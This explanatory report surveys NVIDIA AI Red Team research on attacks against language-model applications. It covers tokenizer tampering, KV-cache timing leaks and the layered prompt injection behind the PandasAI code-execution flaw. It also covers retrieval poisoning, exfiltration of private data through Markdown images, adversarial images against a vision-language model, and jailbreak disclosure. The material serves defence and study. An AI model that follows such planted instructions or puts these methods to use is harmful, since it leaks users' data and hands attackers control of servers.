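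NVIDIA calls this an encoding attack. In a decoding attack, the model correctly produces the ID for "deny", but the altered tokenizer prints "allow", which a person or another program may then act on. Neither attack changes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), so checking the weights file would not reveal the tampering. A log that records only text would show a sensible request followed by an inexplicable answer. One altered tokenizer could also affect many models, because developers often reuse the same tokenizer for hundreds of them.

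The attacker needs permission to change files, either in the online repository that supplies the tokenizer or in the folder where the user's computer caches it. Someone with that access can often do worse things, so the attack's main advantage is that few people would think to check the tokenizer. NVIDIA shows the altered list of IDs but no altered answer from a model, so it is unclear how well the attack would work in a real application. The edit also changes every other "deny" in every prompt, which might make the model behave strangely enough for someone to notice.

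NVIDIA recommends keeping a record of tokenizer versions, checking the file when the application runs, and logging token IDs as well as text. Checking at runtime matters because an attacker could leave the approved file alone and point the application to a different folder. NVIDIA also notes that a tokenizer should give each string its own ID, but that AutoTokenizer, the software most people use to load tokenizers, does not enforce this. Enforcing it would catch the edit above, which gives "deny" and "allow" the same ID, but would miss an attacker who swapped their IDs. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of a trusted copy would catch both.

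Such comparisons have become easier because NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue. The signature covers a list of all the model's files, with a hash for each, so it should protect a tokenizer that comes with the model if the user verifies the signature. *When Tokenizers Drift*, an article by Verma and Zhang for the security company Trend Micro, describes a different kind of harm. Customers typically pay by the token, so a tokenizer that cuts the same text into more pieces raises the bill, whether the cause is an attacker or an accidental flaw.

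### Model files that raise an alarm

The controls so far mostly try to prevent tampering. The team has also worked on detecting theft, using canaries, which are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch. The classic example is a fake password in a file, which alerts the security staff if anyone tries to use it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*, from July 2024, applies the idea to trained models:

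1. A security engineer obtains a unique Internet hostname from Thinkst, a company that runs a canary service.
2. The engineer adds a few instructions to a pickle-based model file, so that any computer that loads the file also looks up the hostname. The model still works as before.
3. The engineer puts the file in private storage, perhaps under a tempting name.
4. An intruder copies the file and loads it. The intruder's computer looks up the hostname, and Thinkst alerts the engineer.

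Each hostname belongs to one file, so the engineer can also tell from the alert which storage area the intruder reached. The method relies on the same feature that makes pickle dangerous. NVIDIA acknowledges this and prefers safer formats, but many organisations still have pickle files and can use them to detect intruders.

The canary detects a stolen model only when someone loads it. It misses a thief who loads the model on a computer with no outside connection, or who extracts the weights without running the file's code. NVIDIA says that well-placed canaries produce few false alarms, but it gives no figures and reports no intruder caught this way. James Ruiz, a cadet at the United States Military Academy, helped build the prototype while he was with the team.

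The technique should become less useful as companies move to safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without any code and so cannot carry this kind of canary. The move is slow, though, and according to the security company JFrog, many companies still use pickle. Some rely on picklescan, which reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and flags the dangerous ones. Hugging Face runs it on uploaded files. Researchers keep finding ways past it. Sonatype, which sells software supply-chain security, found four, and the developers had fixed them all by version 0.0.23. JFrog found three more, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-71347* (2026) records another in versions before 0.0.33. A scanner that searches for known dangerous functions will probably always miss some, so a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe.

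The software that loads a model file can also have flaws. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that libraries from Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA, including NVIDIA's NeMo, could run an attacker's code when they loaded a model file with malicious metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the weights. A company that bans pickle files therefore still has to update its loading software and should preferably load unfamiliar models in a sandbox.

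### How response times can reveal a prompt

The April 2025 study concerns an attacker who doesn't touch any files. Before a server can produce the first word of an answer, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which the model uses as it writes, and stores them in the KV cache. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with exactly the same text, the server can compute that part once and reuse it. This is called prefix caching, and it saves a lot of work when thousands of prompts begin with the same standing instructions. NVIDIA claims that reusing these results across users can make the first word arrive up to five times sooner.

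The saving also leaks information, because a fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* gives the example of a travel assistant whose users share a cache. One user asks for a holiday itinerary for Orlando in August. An attacker then asks about Atlanta in June, Orlando in June and Orlando in August, and times the replies, which come faster the more of the original request a guess matches.

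Text that the application adds to a request can leak in the same way. If the application adds the date after each user's request, an attacker can type the Orlando request followed by a guessed date and learn which day the other user asked. If it adds documents based on the user's identity, the attacker might learn something about documents they have no permission to read.

The following calculation is illustrative. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a model with seven billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100 processor. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first word took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process everything and 32.8 when it could reuse the opening. If the time grows in proportion to length, that is about 33 milliseconds plus 0.055 for each token the server has to process. Suppose a lawyer sends a draft contract of 2,000 tokens to a shared assistant,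 followed by a question. A rival who has a copy of the draft then sends prompts of 2,100 tokens:

| The rival's prompt | Tokens to process | Time to first word |
|---|---|---|
| A different contract | 2,100 | 148.5 ms |
| The same contract and an unrelated question | 100 | 38.5 ms |
| The same contract and 16 correctly guessed tokens of the lawyer's question | 84 | 37.6 ms |

The rival can easily tell that somebody has been working on this contract, because the difference is 110 milliseconds. The lawyer's question is much harder to discover, since 16 correct tokens save only 0.9 milliseconds, which normal variation in network delay could hide. The same is true of the Orlando request, which is only about ten words long. NVIDIA acknowledges that network delay, calls to outside tools and batching of requests make these timing differences harder to detect, and that real servers match text in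 blocks of tokens.

Tests on commercial services support this. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study that NVIDIA cites, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another account and compared the response times with those for new prompts. They used a very strict statistical threshold, so false alarms are unlikely. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings, so these counts may be out of date.

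Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache. They also found that detection fell to chance as the shared text became short.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the difference in response time behind the leak grew with longer shared text and larger models, shrank on faster processors, and disappeared when the server was busy. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size at the one provider where they varied it, perhaps because the provider ran its larger models on faster hardware.

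Prompts with fixed wording are the most exposed. Addagada calculates that guessing a block of 16 unknown tokens means searching about 10^83 combinations. But if a bank's application always asks to "show transactions" for a given account and month, the attacker has to guess just the account number and the month. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities. Addagada argues that checking a particular account takes a single request, but that seems optimistic, because on the figures above a match on one block would save less than a millisecond. An attacker would need a quiet server, a good connection or a longer stretch of matching text.

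### Keeping users' caches apart

NVIDIA's main remedy is to assemble each prompt in this order:

1. the application's standing instructions
2. an identifier for the user or session
3. documents and other material from tools
4. the user's request

The server can reuse text only up to the point where two prompts first differ. Since the application inserts a different identifier for each user after the standing instructions, an attacker's guess can match only those instructions, which are the same for everyone. The Orlando attack fails under this order because the attacker's prompt differs from the victim's before either request begins. NVIDIA says the identifier should be hard to guess, not identify a person, and change from time to time.

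This order preserves most of the speed when the standing instructions are long. Addagada proposes making the same separation inside the server, starting where the private text begins. He estimates that this keeps about 93% of the benefit of full sharing for a prompt with 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, but only about 63% if the common part is 1,500 tokens. He extrapolated these figures from his timings, and he tested the defence against attackers only in simulation.

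Operators can also give each customer a separate cache, which NVIDIA suggests for sensitive or regulated uses. One method is a salt, a value that the server mixes into the labels of cached blocks so that identical text from two customers gets different labels. This protects customers even if a developer assembles the prompt in a risky order. *KV Cache System*, the documentation for NVIDIA's serving software, describes salting as an option, but reuse across requests is on by default, so an operator who hasn't read the documentation may be sharing a cache without knowing it.

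Researchers disagree about how much complete separation reduces the benefit of caching. Gu and colleagues expected most of the benefit to remain, since different users seldom send long identical openings. That is less plausible for an application that puts the same long instructions before every prompt. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that separation increased the typical wait for the first word by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. Pennas and colleagues report up to 30% lower latency with a system of their own that isolates only text that several users have reused suspiciously. Both groups were promoting an alternative to full separation, so they had some reason to test full separation under conditions where it does badly.

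Yan and Zhang's alternative keeps the cache shared but hides the timing differences. Their system counts how many different continuations users try after the same sensitive opening. Once there are too many, it delays replies so that fast ones look like slow ones, and the processor does other work in the meantime. In their tests, three published attacks then did little better than random guessing. But the system deliberately lets the first few guesses through at full speed. The rival with a copy of the contract needs only one, so this defence might not stop him, whereas separate caches would. NVIDIA's advice to limit request rates and watch for streams of near-identical prompts has the same weakness.

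None of these measures helps if an intruder can read the cache directly. *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* covers only timing attacks, but *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) shows that the stored keys and values can be enough to reconstruct what a user typed. It proposes a defence, KV-Cloak, that scrambles the keys and values with a reversible mathematical transformation. In the paper's tests, this reduced the reconstructions to random noise with almost no loss of accuracy.

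## Three recurring flaws in language-model applications

Like the cache leak, most of the flaws that the AI Red Team reports in language-model applications come from the way developers connect a model to other software. In NVIDIA's October 2025 post of practical advice, the team says it has assessed "dozens of AI-powered applications" and picks out its three most significant findings:

- *Code execution*: the application runs code that the model wrote, so an attacker who can influence the model may gain control of the server.
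- *Document permissions*: the application looks up documents for the model without properly controlling who can read them or add to them.
- *Active content*: the application displays images and links from the model's answers, and these can carry private data to an outside server.

The team had been publishing similar advice for two years. Its first general guidance, *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* (November 2023), warned of prompt injection, information leaks and model errors. It advised developers to put a trust boundary after the model, where ordinary software checks the model's output before acting on it.

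In his Black Hat USA talk *Practical LLM Security*, Harang (2024) illustrated the advice with problems the team had seen in deployed systems. He argued that an attacker is anyone who can get text into the prompt, so developers should treat the model's output as if an attacker had written it. Harang also signed the October 2025 post, so the post does not independently confirm the talk.

### Running code that the model wrote

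Many applications use `exec` or `eval` to run Python written by a model, as the shop's assistant did when it drew sales charts. According to NVIDIA, developers may begin with plots and later use the same method for calculations, database queries and data analysis.

The team published its first case, a flaw in LangChain, in August 2023 in NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*. LangChain is an open-source library for building language-model applications. One of its plug-ins took a mathematical question in ordinary language, asked a model for Python code to solve it, and ran the code. The plug-in relied on the instructions around the user's question to keep the model to mathematics. When the team told the model to repeat some code exactly, the plug-in ran that code. The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Others had also found it, and someone reported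 it publicly on 30 January 2023. NVIDIA requested the CVE at the end of March because LangChain had not acted quickly. The team found similar flaws in two other plug-ins, which let an attacker choose the web address a server fetched or the commands a database ran.

The best-documented case is PandasAI, an open-source library from the company SinaptikAI that lets people question their data in ordinary language. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, from November 2025, describes how the team found the flaw during a routine evaluation of an internal analytics tool. Harang's 2024 talk included an unnamed application that was probably the same one, since it also analysed tables of data in Python and he listed the same five layers of attack. Together, the two accounts show how a user's text became a command on the server:

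1. The application asks a model whether the user's question is on topic. The attacker's text contains wording that makes this check approve it.
2. The application extracts two things from the question, the data the user wants and the type of plot. The attacker's text dictates both, and the "data" contains further instructions.
3. The application asks a model to write Python code for that data and plot. The planted instructions claim that the work is already done and supply the code to return.
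4. The library runs the code in a restricted version of Python. The code gets out through a permitted library that had itself imported a module for controlling the operating system.
5. The operating system runs the attacker's command. In NVIDIA's published example, the command only creates an empty file to prove that the attack worked.

The application also showed users its intermediate results, including those of the topic check. This presumably helped Kai Greshake, the team member who built the attack, adjust each layer until it worked.

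PandasAI tried to block dangerous code before running it, which NVIDIA calls sanitisation. But Python offers many routes to the same function. A filter that blocks the `os` module may miss `subprocess`, which can also run commands, or a route through the internals of a harmless library. In another of NVIDIA's demonstrations, the malicious code first adds an entry to the list of things it is allowed to use. The demonstration replaces the language model with a stand-in that always returns malicious code. This is a fair test of the filter, which should stop bad code from any source, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would produce such code.

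An outside researcher publicly reported a first problem in PandasAI on 29 April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more to the maintainers on 27 June 2024. They released a fix on 16 July that stopped NVIDIA's original attack. In October, NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws. PandasAI confirmed its fix on 20 November, but five days later NVIDIA sent a new version of the attack that still worked. The flaw received its number, CVE-2024-12366, on 11 February 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report.

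CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) confirms that the team bypassed the library's restrictions, and credits five of its members. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of 9.8. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), a Luxembourg-hosted copy of the official record, includes a US government assessment that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, but that nobody was known to have used it. CERT/CC lists versions 2.4.3 and earlier as affected, whereas the official record lists only 2.4.0, so someone who checked only the record might wrongly conclude that 2.4.3 was safe.

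SinaptikAI added a security setting with three levels (standard, advanced and none) and a checker that uses a language model to judge whether code is safe. It also released an extension that runs the code in an isolated container. NVIDIA thinks attackers can still get past the checker and regards isolation as the only reliable boundary. Because the container is an extension, developers who upgrade the library and keep the default settings may still run model-written code beside the rest of their application.

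### Permitted functions and sandboxes

NVIDIA prefers that applications not run model-written code. An application can instead work out the user's intention from the model's response and match it to one of a fixed list of functions that developers wrote in advance. If a shop manager asks for sales by country, for example, the model returns "bar chart", "sales" and "country", and ordinary software checks each value against a list before calling a chart function. A successful injection could then produce the wrong chart, but it could not run a command. The drawback is that the manager can no longer request an analysis the developers did not foresee, and handling such requests is often the reason for letting a model write code.

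The 2023 best practices likewise recommend restricting the inputs of plug-ins. An email plug-in might accept only a message number and an operation such as "reply" or "forward", refuse recipients outside the user's address book, and ask the user to confirm before sending anything. In TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), Harang says companies should harden plug-ins until they would be comfortable exposing them to the Internet.

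If an application has to run model-written code, the team wants that code to run in a sandbox. Harang recommends a sandbox with no external network access that lasts only a short time, such as 30 seconds, to limit what an attacker who breaks in can do. His short-term remedy was to block the application's release, though he does not say whether NVIDIA did so.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly*, from December 2024, describes using the web browser, which most people already have, as a sandbox for code written by a language model. Browsers stop web pages from reading the computer's files or switching on the camera without permission. WebAssembly is a compact program format that browsers can run, and Pyodide is a version of Python converted to it. Usually, the server runs the model's code and sends the user a finished chart. With NVIDIA's method, the server instead sends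 a web page containing Pyodide and the code, and the user's browser draws the chart.

Malicious code then has no direct access to the server or to other users. It may also fail because Pyodide lacks a module it needs. NVIDIA argues that this approach is more robust than filtering code and takes less computing power and engineering than giving each program its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. The approach also moves the computation to the user's device. The post explains the design and includes sample code, but gives no timings and no results from attempts to break out.

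The browser protects the user's computer better than it protects the data in the page. Web pages can normally contact other servers, so malicious code might still send out the sales figures it was supposed to plot. If the attacker planted the instructions in a document, the victim is the person whose browser runs the code. A developer who adopts this design should also limit which addresses the page can contact, a step not covered in NVIDIA's post. Isolation matters even more for coding tools, which often run commands on a developer's own machine, and for the agents the team tested in 2026.

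### Documents that the wrong people can read

A language model can draw only on its training data and its prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The application usually converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest. An employee who asks about parental leave might get an answer based on the company's current policy, even if the company wrote it after the model's training ended.

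In its 2023 best practices, NVIDIA recommended RAG as a potentially safer choice than training a model on sensitive documents. A model may eventually repeat what it learned in training to anyone who asks often enough, whereas a document store can check who is asking. This advantage depends on the check, and the October 2025 post lists three common ways in which it fails:

- *The original permissions are wrong.* If somebody accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, the RAG store copies the mistake.
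- *The store does not reproduce the original permissions.* Often the application reads the source with a single access token that can open too much, and nothing afterwards records which employee may see which file.
- *Changes arrive late.* An employee who loses access to a project folder in the morning may still get answers from it until the store next updates.

Harang says the first failure happens because "people are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions" while RAG systems are very good at search. The salary spreadsheet may have been open for years without harm because nobody knew where it was. Once the company installs a RAG assistant, an employee can find the file by asking what a colleague earns. Harang suggests removing messy sources until someone cleans them up, and using the assistant to find badly protected documents.

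NVIDIA also insists that the permission check happen outside the model. If an application relies on the prompt to tell the model which user is asking, an attacker can use prompt injection to impersonate another user. Ordinary software should look up the user's rights and fetch only the documents the user is allowed to open.

Harang described two related leaks that did not make the top three in 2025. One comes from logging. In his example, he keeps notes about job interviews on his laptop and asks a cloud-hosted model to summarise them. The provider's log then holds long excerpts from the notes, which anyone with access to the log can read. He recommends not recording prompts and answers, or at least tightly restricting who can see them.

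The other comes from guardrails, filters that block certain topics. Suppose a company blocks all mention of a secret project. An attacker tries longer and longer guesses at its name, and the assistant replies that it has found nothing until the guess is "cassiterite", which it refuses to discuss. The refusal confirms that the project exists. Harang concludes that guardrails are a supplement, and that the proper way to stop a model from leaking data is to deny it access to the data.

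### Documents that outsiders can write

Permissions for adding documents cause a different problem. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows the address can put text into the assistant's document store. An instruction hidden in that text becomes an indirect prompt injection when the assistant retrieves the message.

The team had described the risk in August 2023, in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*. In its example, an application answered questions about people's book preferences, and text planted in the database made the model return a title the attacker had chosen. In a case from Harang's talk, the attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with one victim so that the victim's assistant would find it. Such an attack is hard to detect because nobody else's answers change.

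An attacker can also make the assistant more likely to retrieve a planted document. Harang cites 2024 research on an attack called Phantom, in which the attacker finds a string of text whose embedding closely matches a chosen subject, then adds an instruction, such as telling the assistant to reply that it doesn't know. This is probably why Harang advises against off-the-shelf embedding models, which an attacker can download and experiment with.

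Closing this gap is hard because the application often exists to read what other people write. A summary of the day's email is useful only if it includes messages from outside, and a search of shared documents is useful because colleagues wrote them. NVIDIA therefore suggests ways to narrow the exposure:

- Keep external email in a separate data source, or let users exclude it.
- Let users choose between their own documents, their organisation's documents and everything.
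- Answer questions on subjects such as human resources only from a tightly controlled set of official documents.
- Use guardrails to check that retrieved documents are relevant to the question.

The official set is the strongest of these options because an outsider would first have to change a document that few people can edit, but it works only for subjects that have official documents. Letting users choose the scope helps only those who choose a narrow one, and that scope would still include an attacker using a colleague's account. The relevance check would catch a careless injection, but a fake travel policy is relevant to a question about travel. Harang adds that answers should link to their sources so that people can check them. NVIDIA acknowledges that developers of an email assistant may have to accept the risk at this stage and rely on defences elsewhere, such as limits on what its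 answers can send out.

### Images and links that carry data out

Chat applications usually format a model's answers, which the model writes in a simple notation called Markdown. Markdown can include an image by giving its web address, which the user's browser contacts to show the image. The address can contain extra text, such as an encoded summary of the conversation, and if it points to an attacker's server, that server logs the whole address. An injected instruction can therefore make the model write an image that sends private data to the attacker as soon as the answer appears. A link can send out data in much the same way, but the user has to click on it, and its visible text can hide the real destination.

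NVIDIA credits this finding to Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who published it in mid-2023. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger writes that Roman Samoilenko discovered the flaw in ChatGPT at the end of March, a few days before Rehberger found it independently. Rehberger also found it in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, shows how a comment or advertisement on the page could take over the chat and send out other information from the page, including a password. He reported this to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. OpenAI also received a report in early April, but its first, partial fix came only that December, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

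The AI Red Team still finds the flaw in new applications. Its October 2025 post recommends one or more of these measures, in this order:

1. Set a content security policy, a rule that the browser enforces, so that images load only from a list of safe sites.
2. Show users the full address of a link before the application opens it, or make links inactive so that users have to copy and paste them.
3. Remove Markdown, web addresses and other active content from the model's output.
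4. As a last resort, switch off active content in the interface altogether.

Harang's advice in 2024 had been stricter. His first recommendation was that developers not allow active content at all, or at least not without some action by the user, and he treated a list of safe sites as the minimum.

Later cases favour his stricter version. The programmer Simon Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes two products whose lists of safe sites failed. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers registered in 2025 and used to receive customers' contact details. The email application Superhuman trusted a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. Researchers showed in January 2026 that a malicious email could make Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. Both companies have fixed the flaws, but a single insecure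 site on such a list can still let data out.

The other measures also have weaknesses. A user who sees a long address full of random-looking letters may not realise that it contains their own messages. Removing active content is easier than filtering Python code because the software can delete every image and address without determining which are harmful, but this would also delete the links to sources that Harang recommends. A developer could have ordinary software add those links from its record of retrieved documents, so that the model never writes an address.

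Switching off images in the chat window may not be enough if the assistant can send content somewhere else that loads them. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without asking, and the inbox loaded outside images. He argues that the only dependable protection is to remove one of three things: the model's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted text, or its ability to send data out. He thinks the last is generally the easiest to remove.

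### Does most of the risk lie in the application?

Harang says in the abstract of his 2024 talk, which appears in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, that most security research studies either harmful output or the model alone, whereas "the majority of non-transferable risk" lies in the whole application. He doesn't define "non-transferable", but it probably means risk that a company cannot pass to the model's supplier and has to handle in its own deployment.

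The team reports no rates for any flaw, so the published evidence does not show whether any of them occurs in most of the applications it assesses. The talk and the October 2025 post also leave out how severe the flaws were and how many developers fixed them. The severity scores of 9.8 belong to flaws in two outside libraries, and the team has published none for NVIDIA's own applications. The post describes the three findings as both the most common and the most impactful, so readers cannot tell which flaws are frequent and which are rare but serious. Harang says RAG applications are over-represented in his talk because they are among the most common the team sees.

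There may also be fewer separate cases than publications, because the layered attack in Harang's talk, the one pictured in the October 2025 post and the PandasAI case from November 2025 all appear to be the same. Willison's collection shows that other companies make the same mistake with active content, although it too includes only flaws that somebody found and published.

Harang's definition of security also favours his conclusion. He treats ethics and fairness as important but outside his subject, and says that making a model disobey its rules is not really a security issue. He discusses attacks on training data and model weights only briefly because others have covered them well. A company that trains its own models, as NVIDIA does, might give those risks more weight than one that rents a model.

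If a model reliably ignored instructions hidden in documents, the failures of read permission would remain, since they require no attack on the model. The PandasAI flaw would also remain, because the attacker was the user, whose requests the model is supposed to follow. Fake instructions in emails and shared documents would mostly stop working, and so would the image leaks that depend on them. The model is therefore part of the cause of those attacks, and NVIDIA wrote in 2023 that prompt injection could not be effectively mitigated in the models of the time. Harang's claim is more convincing as advice about where a company can act, because a developer who cannot repair the model can still correct permissions, isolate code and block outside images.

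## Attacks on image-reading models, and whether a model can have a CVE

Images can be used to leak private data from a chat window. They can also be used to attack the many language models that now accept images in prompts. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, from January 2026, tests an old attack on image classifiers against one of these models.

### How a small change alters the answer

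This attack is called evasion, and it is one of the five model vulnerabilities on the 2023 chart. NVIDIA traces it to 2014, when researchers found that they could control the output of an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of labels) by making changes to a picture too small for a person to notice. Their classifier had labelled a set of different pictures correctly, and after the changes it labelled all of them as ostriches.

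A digital picture is a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Call the list x and the attacker's changes δ. The attacker looks for the δ that makes this difference as large as possible:

score of the wrong answer for (x + δ) − score of the right answer for (x + δ)

No number in the list may change by more than a limit, ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, a change few people would notice.

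An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for δ in small steps. At each step, the attacker uses the model to calculate whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would help, moves every number slightly in the helpful direction, and cuts back any change larger than ε. This method is called projected gradient descent. Small changes are enough because their effects add up. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so if each change moved the score by only 0.0001, together they would move it by about 15.

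### The traffic-light test

The team attacked a three-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google. A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and writes text in reply. PaliGemma 2 converts the picture into tokens, puts them before the question's tokens, and passes the whole sequence to an ordinary language model.

The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was always "should I stop or go?" With the original picture, the model answered "stop". The team then altered the picture over 20 steps to raise the score of "go" and lower the score of "stop". The team assumed the attacker had the complete model and knew the question, but could change only the picture.

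| Step | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 |
| 16 | 5.938 | 13.750 |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 |

The team had set the model to always choose the highest-scoring token, so by step 8 its answer was "go". Language models turn scores into probabilities exponentially, so the final gap of about 8.1 made "go" roughly 3,400 times as likely as "stop". Most of the change after step 4 came from a drop in the score for "stop".

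NVIDIA says the attack needed little change to the picture, but it does not report the size of the change or the value of ε. Readers therefore cannot compare the result with earlier work on classifiers, which usually measures a model's fragility by the size of the change. NVIDIA also tested only one picture, one question and one fairly small model, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. An attacker without a copy of the model would have to estimate which changes to the picture help by sending the model many queries, which the team did not try.

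### What is new compared with older classifiers

A traditional classifier for this task might have two labels, "stop" and "go", and an attacker could at most swap them. A vision-language model can answer with any token in its vocabulary. When the team repeated the attack with "eject" as the goal, the model answered "eject", an output that an application's designers might never have considered.

Ordinary software can easily solve part of this problem by accepting only "stop" and "go" and treating every other answer as an error, which in effect restores the fixed list of labels. But a false "go" would still pass, so a vehicle that relied on such a model would need a second source of information, such as another sensor. NVIDIA recommends checks on inputs and outputs and separate safety controls, along with its own guardrail software. It also suggests adding altered images to a model's training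 and testing.

Attackers can seldom change every pixel that a camera sees, and may control only a patch, such as a sticker on a sign. NVIDIA considers its own patches too brittle to work as physical stickers, because they depend on exact placement, lighting and camera noise. A more plausible target is an agent that operates a computer by reading screenshots. An advertiser controls a banner on a web page, and a screenshot has no shadows or camera noise. If nobody is watching the screen, the patch can be conspicuous.

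Pictures can also carry instructions. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* reports that researchers at the network company Cisco made images containing instructions that a model follows but people cannot read. In two posts from the summer of 2025, NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* and *How Hackers Exploit AI’s Problem-Solving Instincts*, the team showed that models can take instructions from pictures and visual puzzles, which filters for suspicious text miss. The team therefore applies its defences to the model's outputs and actions, for example by requiring explicit approval before an agent runs a command.

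### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

When security researchers find a weakness in a product, they normally ask for a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that MITRE maintains with backing from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Each flaw gets a number and a short description, so that the researchers, the vendor and its customers know they mean the same flaw. The CVE for PandasAI, for instance, lists a library and a version, so anyone can check whether they use it.

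The altered traffic light shows a weakness in PaliGemma 2, so it might seem to deserve a number too. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, argues that it does not:

1. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A trained model is a file of numbers. Other software loads it, decides who may query it and acts on the answers.
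3. Most CVEs that people propose for models really describe a flaw in that software, tampering somewhere in the supply chain, or a statistical property such as a tendency to memorise training data.
4. A model that gives a wrong answer to a hostile input is still performing inference as designed. The failure lies with the application that did not detect or limit the input.
5. A CVE should help users identify and repair a particular flaw. A number which records that one model is open to evasion only repeats something that is true of all models.

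NVIDIA then goes through the main types of attack:

| Attack | Where NVIDIA locates the weakness |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | A service that allows unrestricted queries or reveals too much detail |
| Recovering training data | A system without query monitoring or privacy protection |
| Evasion and jailbreaks | An application that does not detect or limit hostile inputs |
| Code hidden in a model file | The file format, or the framework that loads it |
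| Deliberately poisoned training data | Possibly the model itself |

(A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards.) Poisoning is the exception because it produces a specific file, with a specific hidden behaviour, that a company could look up and delete. Even here, NVIDIA thinks checking where a model came from is often the better remedy.

To support the fourth step, NVIDIA compares models with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, such as a login page, and the application passes them to the database. The database works as designed, so the application gets the CVE. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a developer can reliably separate commands from data in a database query but not in a prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that the line between legitimate use and manipulation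 is harder to draw in natural language than in a database language.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that, as of September 2022, only one CVE in the US government's vulnerability database concerned a machine learning model. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, Proofpoint's email filter put its scores in message headers. An attacker could collect the scores, build a copy of the model and use it to write malicious emails that the filter would rate favourably. This extraction attack got a CVE, but the entry names the email product, and Proofpoint could stop the leak by removing the scores from the headers, so the case fits NVIDIA's argument fairly well.

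The people who run the CVE catalogue seem to lean the same way. Five days after NVIDIA's post, their AI working group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft guide and said that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Keller's *No CVE, no problem?* describes an early conclusion by the group that a prompt injection should generally not receive a CVE if it only gets past a filter, but can if it exposes personal data or causes another conventional security failure. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 CVEs under prompt injection, the newest of which concerns a business application's chat assistant.

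### The case for a shared register of model flaws

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to NVIDIA's post. The strongest opposing case is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. They argue that developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know of it, and that the same one may work on several companies' models. But the person who finds it often has no safe place to report it.

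In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but under confidentiality agreements that may prevent a researcher from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC, which coordinated the PandasAI disclosure. The new organisation would grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at once, and help the researcher publish after a fix.

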